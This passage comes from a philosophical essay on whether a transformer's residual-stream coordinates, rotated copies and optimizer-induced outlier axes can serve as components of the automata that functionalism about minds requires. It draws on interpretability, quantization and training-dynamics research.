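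Real models have this problem on a much larger scale. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a typical 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Even a single MLP layer usually has more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' activities generally can't be recovered from the vector the layer writes.

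Training may also give some parts of a model the function of removing information. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines this in a small transformer. One component writes to the stream, others read what it wrote, and a later component reads it and erases it by writing its negative. The virtual weights would still show a link from the original writer to neurons after the erasure, along with an opposing link from the eraser. The automaton would therefore contain two influences that cancel, even though the information is no longer in the physical stream.

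There is a reply based on how much the stream reveals about the model's input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that under common conditions, including smooth activation functions, different prompts almost surely give different vectors at the last token. They made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that the conditions of the proof hold for GPT-2, so the only difficulty is computing the prompt efficiently. If the vector determines the prompt, it also determines every neuron activity that led to it, because the network is deterministic. (This last step is an inference.)

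The theorem is compatible with the loss of A, B and D. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and finitely many points can fit into a space without coinciding. A CSA also has to handle combinations of activities that no prompt produces, and some of those do coincide. To read A's old value from the stream, we would also have to find the prompt and run the network again. If we allowed components that depend on the whole physical state so indirectly, a complete record of past inputs would contain them too, which the independence condition was meant to exclude.

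### Adding past values to the state

We could extend the automaton's state vector to include the activities of all earlier neurons, with a rule that each activity keeps its value after the network computes it. A network implements this automaton only if some part of the network holds the old values and later neurons depend on that part.

Software that runs a trained model normally overwrites old activities. During training, software often keeps some to calculate weight changes, but later layers still read only the stream. If an experimenter changed A's stored activity from 1 to 2 after A had written to the stream, C's input would stay at 2 in the network. In the automaton, the same change would raise C's input from 2 to 7. The stored value therefore doesn't play the component's causal role.

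A better repair is to let update rules refer to earlier times, so that C's input can depend on A's earlier activity. If the experimenter changes A when the network first computes it, C's input changes by 5 for each unit of A. Causal explanations often skip intermediate steps, as when we say that a switch turns on a lamp without mentioning the wire. However, the next state in a CSA depends only on the current state and input, so this repair replaces the definition. It also will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a mind's state at a moment depends on the physical state at that moment.

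Some recent architectures keep past values for later layers to use. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, replaced the running sum with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, computed for each layer with weights that depend on the input. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, describe this mechanism as a memory that holds a copy of every earlier output. Changing a stored output would change what later layers receive, so these outputs could be components in Chalmers's sense.

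Individual neurons would still not qualify on this basis, because each MLP layer adds up its neurons' contributions before storing the result. To save memory, models may also add up the outputs of several layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model that keeps one sum for every eight layers, counting attention layers separately. In such a model, the stored components would be a few long vectors, and the choice of axes within each vector would remain open.

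For a standard transformer, the most defensible automaton that doesn't depend on axes in the residual stream has the neurons and attention patterns as components, along with the whole stream as a single vector-valued component. Virtual weights then summarize how the neurons influence one another through the stream, without replacing it.

### Cores in separately trained models

A vector-valued component need not include the whole stream. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, searched for small subspaces that are enough for a task and that recur when researchers train a model again from different random weights. A subspace is a set of directions together with all their combinations, such as a plane within three-dimensional space. The method has four steps:

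1. Record a layer's activity on many inputs, and subtract the average. This gives a matrix H with one row per input.
2. Calculate the Jacobian of the relevant outputs for each input, and stack these in a matrix J.
3. Use the product HJᵀ to find directions along which the activity varies and the output is sensitive. The strongest of these span the core.
4. Remove everything outside the core, to test whether the core is sufficient for the task. Then remove the core itself, to test whether it is necessary.

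Rotating the model turns H into HRᵀ and J into JRᵀ, which leaves HJᵀ unchanged. The core therefore rotates with the model, as a rotation-invariant account requires.

In the simplest experiment, three one-layer transformers learned to predict a sequence that moves around a cycle of four states. At each step, the sequence stays in the same state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next one. The models' activity had 64 dimensions.

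| Property | Result in the three models |
|---|---|
| Size of the core | 3 dimensions in each |
| Accuracy with only the core | 74.8%, the same as for the intact model |
| Accuracy without the core | 24% to 26%, where chance is 25% |
| Angles between different models' cores | 76 to 89 degrees |
| Canonical correlations between cores | 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Eigenvalues of the core's step-by-step changes | 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.48 to 0.51 (true values: 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.50) |

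The large angles are unsurprising because different models have no shared axes for the stream. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space would typically be about as far apart. The evidence for a match comes from the last two rows.

Canonical correlations measure how strongly weighted combinations of one core's coordinates correlate with weighted combinations of the other's on the same inputs. In a larger test with twelve models, the first two correlations were fairly high even for random subspaces, at 0.89 and 0.65. The third was more informative, at 0.95 for the cores, 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.45 for cores from untrained models. As Oskin points out, any invertible linear map leaves these correlations unchanged, not just rotations, so a high value doesn't show that two cores have the same lengths and angles, which a rotation would preserve.

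Schiffman got the eigenvalues by fitting a matrix that predicts the core's state at each token from its state at the previous one. Eigenvalues describe how such a matrix stretches, shrinks or turns patterns, and they don't depend on the choice of axes. But the tokens came from the four-state process, so any subspace that cleanly encodes the current state would yield the same eigenvalues. The match shows that the models encode the same information in a similarly simple form, but it is weaker evidence that they compute their predictions in the same way.

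Schiffman also studied subject-verb agreement in six language models, from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Qwen2.5, with 32 billion. In each, the core was a single direction. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal. Keeping only this direction gave scores of at least 0.91, removing it gave 0.10 to 0.24, and reversing it gave less than 0.10. The scores after removal are probably below chance because in test sentences such as "The key to the cabinets", matching the verb to the nearer noun gives the wrong answer. Positions along the direction correlated at 0.62 to 0.94 across model families.

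A harder task was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This required a core at the repeated name and another at the final token, which together had 16 to 143 dimensions. Schiffman fitted a matrix that predicts the second core's state from the first's. He then replaced the first core's state with one from a sentence that repeated the other name. A model's own matrix predicted an average of 77% of the resulting change in the second core. A matrix from another model predicted 60% after he aligned the two models' activity. If we treat each core as a vector-valued component, this matrix looks like an approximate update rule that different models share, though Schiffman does not describe it in those terms.

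### Whether a core supplies components

Removing a core has the same effect whichever axes we use to describe it, as with the function-specific blocks that Saha and colleagues found. Schiffman notes that the tests apply to the subspace as a whole, and do not imply that each of its dimensions is necessary or that the rest of the activity carries no information about the task. A one-dimensional core, like the one for agreement, therefore gives us a single direction, but a core with several dimensions gives us only a subspace, which we can treat as one component or try to divide further.

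The way a core's state changes can sometimes divide the core further without any choice of axes. In the four-state task, the eigenvalue 0.50 belongs to a line along which odd- and even-numbered states differ, and the pair 0.75 ± 0.25i belongs to a plane that represents the position on the cycle. This suggests two components, a number and a point in a plane, although on normal inputs the position on the cycle already determines whether the state is odd or even.

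Such divisions may not recur from one model to another. Schiffman trained three transformers to add numbers modulo 53, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. All three learned to represent addition as rotation in several planes at once, but they used different sets of rotations. After the models had mastered the task, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 with continued training under a penalty on large weights. If each plane were a component, the automaton would have gained many components while its behavior stayed the same.

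One could respond by counting only what all successful models have in common. Schiffman was inspired by a theorem that every linear control system has a smallest version with the same input-output behavior, unique up to a change of coordinates. This goes too far for a functionalist, because two linear systems that behave alike always share their smallest version. Identifying a system's organization with that version would again reduce functionalism to behaviorism. The symmetry of the residual stream justifies ignoring the choice of axes, but not ignoring extra rotations that a particular network computes.

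## Rotated copies and the view that one network implements many automata

Suppose engineers copy a trained language model and multiply a rotation into every matrix in the copy that reads from or writes to the residual stream. Up to rounding, the copy gives the same answers as the original and its neurons have the same activities. Only the numbers stored for the stream differ. Anyone who thinks that minds depend on an automaton's components has to say whether the two models have the same components. Engineers often make such copies because rotating a model makes it easier to compress.

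### Why engineers rotate models

Ashkboos and colleagues use rotation to make models smaller. They choose axes that concentrate as much of the stream's variation as possible in a few coordinates. Rotating the model to these axes does not reduce its accuracy. They then delete the least active coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. This removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks attempted without worked examples. The much smaller Phi-2 kept 90%.

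Engineers also rotate models before quantization, which stores their numbers with fewer bits. At four bits, a group of numbers shares one scale, set by the largest number in the group (Jokar 2026, *Transforms for LLM Quantization*). Suppose the group is (21, 1, 1, −1) and each number must be stored as a whole multiple of the scale, from −7 to 7. The scale has to be 3 to reach 21, so the other three numbers round to zero. A rotation that mixes all four coordinates in equal amounts turns the group into (11, 11, 11, 9). The scale is now only 1.57, and the rounded group is (11, 11, 11, 9.43). Rotating back gives about (21.2, 0.8, 0.8, −0.8), which is much closer to the original than (21, 0, 0, 0).

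Jokar found that rotating one real set of activations reduced the ratio of the largest value to the typical value from 28 to 5. Most research methods that quantize to four bits now start with a rotation or a similar transformation, but released models vary. Jokar reports that the leading mixture-of-experts models of 2025 and 2026 (which send each token through only some of their parts) store four-bit weights without this step, while some other developers release rotated models.

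*LIRQuant* (2026) describes a method that keeps the entire residual stream in a rotated basis. It merges the gains and the rotation into the weights, so the rotated model is exactly equivalent to the original before rounding. It then rounds the weights and inputs of the matrix multiplications, and leaves normalization, rotary encoding and attention scores at 16 bits. *ConQuR* (2026) also preserves the computation at full precision. The weights cannot absorb a rotation of the neurons, so *PrismQuant* (2026) rotates the neurons' activities while the model runs, after the network has computed each one along its native axis.

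*ReSpinQuant* (2026) applies different rotations to different layers, so the stream has to change basis between layers. The method approximates this change because computing it exactly would be slow. If the stored coordinates were the components, such a model would have different components at different depths.

### Rounding and the match between copies

The copies are exactly equivalent only if activities are real numbers. A computer can store only finitely many values for each coordinate, so the possible states of the stream form a grid whose lines run parallel to the stored axes. A rotation moves most grid points off the grid, so the computer rounds them.

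For example, suppose the computer can store only whole numbers, and we rotate a two-coordinate stream by 45 degrees. The state (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71), which rounds to (1, 1). The state (2, 0) becomes (1.41, 1.41), which also rounds to (1, 1). No state ends up at (0, 2). So even the total states of the two models do not match one to one.

At ordinary precision the grid is much finer, and the weight-rotation test of 2023 found only small differences in performance. A functionalist might group neighboring values into one substate to ignore these differences, but the groups also depend on the axes. If each substate covers a range of one coordinate, every combination of substates is a box with sides parallel to the axes, and a rotation tilts the box. To separate the effects of rotation from those of rounding, we can treat activities as real numbers, as Chalmers's extension of the CSA allows.

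### What a rotation preserves

Consider a stream with two coordinates and a single neuron, without normalization. The neuron reads x₁, applies ReLU and adds the result to x₂. If we count this as one step, the rules are

x₁′ = x₁ and x₂′ = x₂ + ReLU(x₁).

Rotating the stream by 45 degrees gives a copy that stores y₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. The neuron's activity is still ReLU(x₁), which in the new coordinates is a = ReLU((y₁ + y₂)/√2). The copy's rules are

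y₁′ = y₁ − a/√2 and y₂′ = y₂ + a/√2.

If the original starts at (2, 1), it moves to (2, 3). The copy starts at (0.71, 2.12) and moves to (−0.71, 3.54), which is (2, 3) rotated. The same holds for every starting point, so each total state of one model has exactly one counterpart in the other, and the transitions match. If we give each total state a single label, the two models implement the same automaton.

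The original and its rotated copy don't implement the same CSA if the parts are the stored coordinates. The original has a component, x₁, that never changes. To find this component in the copy, we would need to map the values of y₁ or y₂ to substates that never change. But a single step can lower y₁ by any amount, depending on y₂, so the mapping would have to give every value of y₁ the same substate. The same is true of y₂, which a single step can raise by any amount. So neither stored coordinate in the copy can play the role of x₁.

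In a real model, most neurons affect nearly every coordinate of the stream, so the two sets of rules would look more alike. The individual coordinates still wouldn't match, even though the total states do, because each number the copy stores mixes many of the original coordinates and doesn't determine any of them.

Each view of components therefore has its own verdict on the two models. (These verdicts are inferences, since the work on compression does not discuss automata.)

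| What the components are | How the two residual streams compare |
|---|---|
| Units, because the computer stores them separately | They have different components |
| Units, but only where the network operates on each one separately | Neither stream's coordinates are components |
| Directions that the computation picks out | They have the same components, with different stored coordinates |
| Only what survives every rotation | They have the same component, which is the whole stream |
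| The coordinates along any admissible axes, with one automaton for each set of axes | They implement the same collection of automata |

The neurons cause no disagreement, because they receive the same inputs and have the same activities in both models.

### The case for pluralism

On the pluralist view, in the last row of the table, we need not choose between sets of axes. Chalmers accepts that most physical systems implement more than one automaton. Every system implements a trivial CSA with one state, and a computer can run several programs at once or run one program through another. He expects a brain to implement many automata, which differ in the part of the brain they describe and in their level of detail. An observer can choose which description to use, but each one is objectively true or false. Computation would be trivial only if every system implemented every CSA, but very few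 systems implement any given complex one.

Chalmers also considers a future computer that runs two AI programs, each sufficient for a mind. We would expect two minds, so he suggests ascribing mental properties to a system paired with a CSA instead of to the system alone. He applies this to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese produces Chinese answers by following a program by hand. In Chalmers's view, the person's brain supports one CSA and the marks on the paper support another, so a mind there might understand Chinese even though the person does not.

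A pluralist about axes can extend this to rotations. For every rotation of the stream, there is a CSA whose components are the coordinates along the rotated axes, and the network follows all its transitions, including those that never occur on a normal run. The original model and its copy implement the same collection of CSAs. The CSA that each implements along its stored axes is one that the other implements along different axes. The collection is a continuum, and specifying a single rotation of the stream of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 8.4 million angles.

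Pluralism has clear attractions. It avoids an apparently arbitrary choice, and it explains why experiments on single units and experiments on directions can both succeed. It also treats the model and its copy as equals without denying that the stream has parts.

However, the pluralist view goes further than Chalmers does, because his separate-regions requirement admits only the stored axes. The pluralist needs a weaker condition, and Geiger and colleagues offer one. They call a one-to-one redescription of a system's variables a translation. Any translation comes with operations on the original system that work like interventions on the new variables. These operations are modular, so we can change one new variable without changing the others. In a rotated stream, for example, adding a vector of length 1 along a rotated axis to the stored vector raises that coordinate by 1 and leaves the other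 rotated coordinates unchanged.

Their account builds on a definition of when two causal models describe the same system. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) concludes that we can view the variables of the transformed model as causal entities in their own right when the definition applies. If this is correct, a rotated coordinate is as much a cause as a stored one.

### Equivalent sets of causal variables

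Philosophers of causation have met the same problem. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes asks what happens when we replace the variables describing a causal system with a different but equivalent set. One example is a pair of particles on a line. Each particle stays where it is unless something moves it, and their starting positions are drawn independently from the same normal distribution.

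We can rotate these variables much as we rotated the stream. If the positions are p₁ and p₂, let u = (p₁ + p₂)/√2 and v = (p₂ − p₁)/√2. Like p₁ and p₂, u and v stay the same unless something changes them. Rotating two independent normal variables with the same spread gives two more such variables, so u and v also have the same statistics as p₁ and p₂. Neither the laws nor the observations give us a reason to prefer one pair over the other.

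Moving one particle and leaving the other alone would not settle the matter, because whether an action counts as a manipulation of a given variable depends on which other variables are in the set. Spirtes, who stresses this dependence, defines a manipulation of some variables as an action that sets them and does nothing to the rest of the set. Moving the first particle manipulates p₁ alone in the set of positions, but it changes both u and v. To manipulate u alone, we would have to move both particles the same distance in the same direction.

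In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) takes Spirtes's result to suggest that there is no "correct" set of causal variables. The paper extends the result to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. The title refers to Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. "Green" and "blue" can be defined in terms of "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" just as easily as the reverse, so the definitions alone don't show which words are more basic. Eberhardt then asks how far possible interventions or a preference for simpler systems can help us choose between sets of variables.

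Considering which interventions are possible doesn't seem to help in choosing axes for the residual stream. Stored coordinates are easier to change than rotated ones, but in the rotated copy the reverse is true. In *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, Dong proposes that an intervention is well defined if the effect of interest is well defined and the intervention is a suitable means of identifying it. Changes along rotated axes appear to meet this standard, because adding a given vector to the stream has a definite effect on the model's output. Interventions are more useful for choosing axes in an MLP layer, because ReLU cannot produce some combinations of rotated coordinates.

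Simplicity is a better criterion in the network with one neuron. The original description is simpler than the rotated one, because one component never changes and the other depends on it in a simple way. The copy has the same simple description if we use (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and (y₂ − y₁)/√2 as its components, since these equal x₁ and x₂. So if we always prefer the simplest rules, we find the same components in both models. This supports the view that components are directions set by the computation, and counts against pluralism.

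Simplicity doesn't always select one set of axes, though. Spirtes's particles obey equally simple rules along every rotated pair of axes. In a large network, which axes give the simplest description may also depend on how we measure simplicity, for example by counting connections or the bits needed to write down the weights.

It is also unclear why having a mind should depend on which description is simplest. *The problem of variable choice* (2016) assumes that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, which is reasonable when the aim is to explain or predict. But in his reply to Putnam, where the question is whether something has a mind, Chalmers refuses to rely on a similar distinction between "natural" and "unnatural" physical states. He sees no objective way to draw it, and having a mind should be an objective matter. A functionalist who relies on simplicity would need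 an objective measure of it and a reason to think it matters to experience.

### One mind or many

Chalmers's case of two AI programs does not support the conclusion that a network with one mind must have a continuum of minds, even if mental properties belong to pairs of systems and CSAs and the network implements a continuum of CSAs. The two programs are independent, since someone could stop either one and let the other continue, and the state of one does not determine the state of the other. The rotated automata lack this independence because a stream's coordinates along one set of axes determine its coordinates along every other set, and nobody could stop one of the automata without stopping them all.

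Chalmers's view of the brain also suggests that we shouldn't count one mind for each automaton. If a brain implements one automaton at the level of neurons and several at coarser levels, few people would conclude that each level adds another person. Anyone who accepts the proposal about pairs therefore already needs a rule for when two pairs involve the same mind. A natural rule would treat two automata as one mind when each one's state always determines the other's and they run on the same parts of the same machine.

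Chalmers has since discussed how many subjects a single AI system supports. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports that he considers several candidates for what a person is talking to when they talk to a language model: the model itself, a particular piece of hardware running it, a "thread" with the memory and context of one conversation, and a "virtual instance" that can persist across conversations. These candidates differ in what is running, where it runs and how long it lasts. Describing one thread along new axes changes none of these, so it does not seem to add a subject.

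If the network has a mind at all, the rotated automata are better understood as describing one mind than many. A defender of many minds could object that perfect correlation is not identity, since two computers that run the same program on the same inputs always have matching states but might still support two minds. Those computers are separate systems, even if their states never diverge, because one could break while the other continued. Two rotated descriptions of the same network are different, because one could never fail while the other still held.

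This conclusion weakens pluralism as a separate view. If all the rotated CSAs describe the same mind, the mind doesn't depend on how we divide the stream into coordinates. We could then specify what it does depend on without that division, as defenders of rotation-invariant structure propose.

### Counting automata up to translation

More precisely, we can count two CSAs as the same automaton if a permitted translation turns one into the other. If we permit rotations of the residual stream, the model and its rotated copy implement one automaton that we can write down in many ways, just as we can express one temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

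The answer depends on which translations we permit, and Geiger and colleagues give an example of one that seems to go too far. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects exhibit the same relation. One circuit has a variable for each pair that records whether its objects match. Another has such a variable only for the first pair, and computes the final answer directly from all four objects. We can still calculate whether the second pair matches from that variable and the final answer, so a translation turns the second circuit into the first.

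This resembles the exchange of R for D in the shift register. The translation preserves all information, but it assigns the second circuit an intermediate step that the circuit doesn't seem to take. To imitate a change to one of the first circuit's variables, an experimenter may have to replace some of the second circuit's rules instead of just changing its values. Rotating the stream is much less drastic, because an experimenter can imitate any change to a rotated coordinate by changing stored values.

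If we permit every translation, implementation becomes trivial again. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others, which shows that a network then implements every algorithm for a task, provided it performs the task correctly, is large enough, and has layers that lose little information. The theorem guarantees that the translations exist, but they are so complicated that Sutter and colleagues could not find them even by training flexible reversible networks.

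Geiger and colleagues accept this permissive notion as a minimal account of implementation, and add their restrictions when they discuss explanation. Researchers want explanations that predict what a system will do on new inputs and after further training. A translation is unlikely to help them make these predictions if its variables are unrelated to how the system works. This explains why researchers often consider only linear translations, although Geiger and colleagues think the right restriction may vary with the system and the task.

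That approach suits interpretability research, where people choose descriptions for a purpose, but not a functionalist who thinks that implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind. If every translation counted, any sufficiently large network with the right behavior would implement the right automaton, and functionalism would again be close to behaviorism. Such a functionalist has to include the restriction in the definition of implementation.

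The most defensible restriction is probably to permit only translations that the weights can absorb. These leave the form of every operation unchanged, which is a reason to treat them as changes of notation. The restriction allows rotations of the stream but not of ReLU neurons. It would also exclude the translation between the two circuits, because that translation changes what the variables depend on. This is stricter than most interpretability research, which allows a translation to rotate any layer. Under this restriction, one network still implements many automata, but this is harmless because they are all versions of the same automaton.

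### The contrast with integrated information theory

Integrated information theory holds that a physical system's causal power, not its computation, determines whether it is conscious. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort objections to conscious AI by level of description. They place this theory at the level of physical organization, below algorithms, because it ties consciousness to causal power. On this theory, two systems can perform the same computation and differ in consciousness, as in Hanson and Walker's pairs of relabeled systems.

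The network with one neuron shows how a rotation could matter. Suppose someone builds it with a separate physical element for each coordinate of the stream. In the original, the first element affects the second but not the reverse. Under the theory, a system with only one-way influence between its parts has no integrated information, so this one would not be conscious. In the rotated copy, each element affects the other, so its integrated information could be greater than zero. The two devices would have matching total states and transitions, but under the theory only the rotated copy could be conscious.

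On an ordinary computer, however, the original model and its copy can run on the same chip, which performs the same kinds of multiplication on different stored numbers. The relevant physical units would be parts of the chip, and the coordinates of the stream need not correspond to any of them. Rotating the stream would matter only if it changed how the parts of the chip affect one another.

The theory also has an exclusion rule, under which only the system with the most integrated information among overlapping candidates can be conscious. A defender of the theory can therefore avoid a continuum of minds without counting automata up to translation. But computational functionalists will reject this solution, because consciousness could then depend on physical differences that don't affect the computation.

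## Whether coordinates singled out by the training algorithm are components

In a trained transformer, a few of the residual stream's stored coordinates usually take values far larger than the rest, in the same positions for almost every input. Nothing in the architecture leads us to expect this, since rotating the stream and its weights together leaves the computation unchanged, so training is the likely cause. If training gives the stream a privileged basis, a functionalist might want to take the axes of that basis as components after all. The researchers who study these outliers want to know where they come from and how to get rid of them, so each step below from their results to automaton components is an inference.

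### Measuring alignment with the stored axes

Tim Dettmers reported that some coordinates in large transformers were up to 20 times larger than any others. In 2023, Elhage and colleagues looked for such coordinates in a language model with 200 million parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch of 128 passages. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates.

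They also wanted a measure that didn't need a threshold, and chose kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. If m is the average of the coordinates xᵢ,

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − m)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − m)²)².

Suppose one of a vector's 1,000 coordinates is 30 and the others are 1 or −1 in about equal numbers. The vector's kurtosis is about 224. If we replace the 30 with a 1, it falls to 1.

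The kurtosis along random axes should be close to 3 for any vector. A random rotation points the vector in a random direction, and a standard way to generate a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same normal distribution and rescale. The rotated coordinates therefore look like samples from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. In the example, the rotation would spread the 30 over all the coordinates, contributing only about 30/√1000 ≈ 0.95 in magnitude to each.

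Elhage and colleagues found values far above 3 along the stored axes. When they applied a random rotation to the same activity, the values were almost exactly 3. The test works in one direction only. A kurtosis above 3 means that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 could also occur along special axes if the features themselves happened to be normally distributed. (Many papers subtract 3 and report "excess kurtosis", so that a normal distribution scores 0.)

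### Training with built-in rotations

Elhage and colleagues trained a model without LayerNorm's slight dependence on the axes. It performed just as well as one with LayerNorm, and its extreme values were, if anything, more pronounced. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) also found outliers in models with a single normalization scale for the whole vector.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might help a model to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. Rotating a trained model had barely changed its performance, but rounding could still matter during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two models that applied fixed random rotations whenever a layer read from or wrote to the stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different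 rotation for every read and write, so that no two of its layers worked along the same axes.

Both models learned as well as an ordinary one, and in both the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. But in the model with a shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the activity along the axes that the layers' weights used. With independent rotations, only slight traces appeared, mostly in early layers. So the outliers follow the axes of the stored weights rather than those of the stored stream, and they become large only when many layers share the same axes. This is strong evidence that rounding in the stream does not cause them.

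The shared-rotation model also makes it harder to use training to justify treating the stored coordinates as components, because the computer stores the stream along one set of axes and training favors another.

### How Adam favors some axes

Elhage and colleagues tentatively blamed Adam, for many years the standard algorithm for training transformers. Training algorithms use the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss changes with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and changes the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. A weight whose gradients are consistently small therefore changes about as much as one whose gradients are large.

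The trouble is that squaring does not commute with rotation, as Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, points out. Take a gradient of (3, −1) and a rotation of 45 degrees:

- Squaring each entry gives (9, 1), and rotating that gives (5.66, 7.07).
- Rotating first gives (2.83, 1.41), and squaring each entry of that gives (8, 2).

On its first step, Adam divides each entry of the gradient (3, −1) by its own size, so the step is proportional to (1, −1), apart from the minus sign that makes it go downhill. In a rotated copy of the network, the gradient is (2.83, 1.41) and the step is proportional to (1, 1). Rotating this back gives (1.41, 0), which is not parallel to (1, −1). SGD would step along (3, −1) in both networks, after the second step is rotated back. SGD is therefore equivariant under rotation and Adam is not. Singh notes that Adam does respect reorderings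 of the coordinates and changes of sign, so it singles out the native axes as a set without preferring any one of them.

A direct comparison supports the suspicion. In a transformer with 12 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The models were compared at the same loss, which SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach. Kaul and colleagues saw the same pattern in GPT-2-style models, with a kurtosis of about 140 for Adam and 3 for SGD. RMSProp, which like Adam divides by the root of the averaged squared gradients, gave 70. Their SGD model made worse predictions than the others, so its low kurtosis might have been due to poor training. The first comparison avoids this problem because its models had the same loss.

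Kaul and colleagues also designed OrthoAdam, which runs Adam on rotated gradients. It removed the outliers without making the model worse. When they combined it with a modified softmax, kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that kurtosis grows less when a small constant in Adam's denominator is raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. That fits the explanation, because a larger constant makes Adam divide the updates to different weights by more similar numbers, which brings it closer to SGD.

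None of this explains why a few coordinates become enormous, but McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) offer a partial explanation in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, so weights stay large only if the gradients counteract it. In Pythia-410m, an open language model, the gradients on the weights that write to the largest coordinates were only about a hundredth of the size needed to do this. But Adam divides each update by the root of the average squared gradient, which is also small when gradients are small and persistent, and this magnified the updates enough to outweigh the decay.

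Which coordinates grow seems to depend on chance. In a model with 51 million parameters, the largest coordinate was number 207 in one training run and number 263 in another. In Pythia-410m, the three coordinates that ended up largest were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. McClendon and colleagues could not explain why some large coordinates stayed large and others collapsed.

### Sorting the training algorithms

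Singh sorted nine training algorithms by whether they are rotation-equivariant. The equivariant ones are SGD, Muon, Shampoo and "scalar-Adam", a variant of Adam that divides every weight's step by the same number. Muon and Shampoo process each weight matrix as a whole. Adam, RMSProp, Adafactor, Lion and signum are not equivariant because they apply a nonlinear function to individual entries.

Muon takes a running average of gradient matrices, G, and sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. If G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Σ holds the singular values, the result is UVᵀ. Rotating G on either side rotates U or V but doesn't change the singular values, so Muon's step rotates with the gradient.

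To test the sorting, Singh trained pairs of small transformers, called "twins", to add numbers modulo 47. The twins in a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had a rotation built into the queries and keys of each attention head. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the twins continued to match except for rounding noise. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%. With Muon, they diverged late in training, but no further than two copies that began with a tiny random difference.

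These experiments concern the symmetry inside attention heads, not the residual stream, and they don't measure outliers. But they show, as kurtosis cannot, that Adam's bias toward certain axes changed what the heads computed and not just the coordinates we use to describe them, because the product W_QᵀW_K stays the same when we change the axes inside a head.

*How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) reports a similar effect in a two-layer ReLU network that sorted points on a plane into two classes. Adam learned a curved boundary between the classes. After the researchers rotated the data by less than six degrees, Adam learned a straight boundary, which was further from the ideal one than the boundary learned by gradient descent (SGD without the randomness). Gradient descent's boundary rotates with the data.

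### Outliers in models trained with Muon

Muon is now common in large-scale training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. But developers rarely use Muon for every parameter. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) describes an arrangement in which Muon updates the matrices inside the layers, while AdamW, a version of Adam that handles weight decay separately, updates the embeddings, output matrix, biases and normalization gains.

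Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, measured how much the leftovers matter. They trained versions of a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each:

| Training setup | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 |
| Muon for the embeddings as well | 361 |
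| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and an extra matrix that mixes the embedding coordinates | 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and one normalization gain for the whole vector | 67 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and both of these changes | 0.04 |

The model with both changes stayed free of outliers through training on a trillion tokens. Replacing Adam with Muon inside the layers helped very little by itself. Normalization gains, which are part of the architecture, also encourage outliers. Engineers can merge the gains into the reading matrices after training, but during training each gain is a separate weight tied to one native axis. So an architectural choice can favor certain axes during training even if the finished network doesn't need it.

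Other measurements are mixed. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six training algorithms on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Muon consistently had the lowest ratio of largest to median activation, but Shampoo, which Singh classes as equivariant, had the highest. *S2D* (2026) reports large outliers with both AdamW and Muon. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models after further training on particular tasks and found clearly lower kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on only four of eight tasks.

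Knowing which algorithm trained a model thus does not reliably show whether its stream has favored axes. An equivariant algorithm does not itself favor any axes, but it does not cancel the effect of gains or embeddings that do.

### What extreme coordinates do in a trained model

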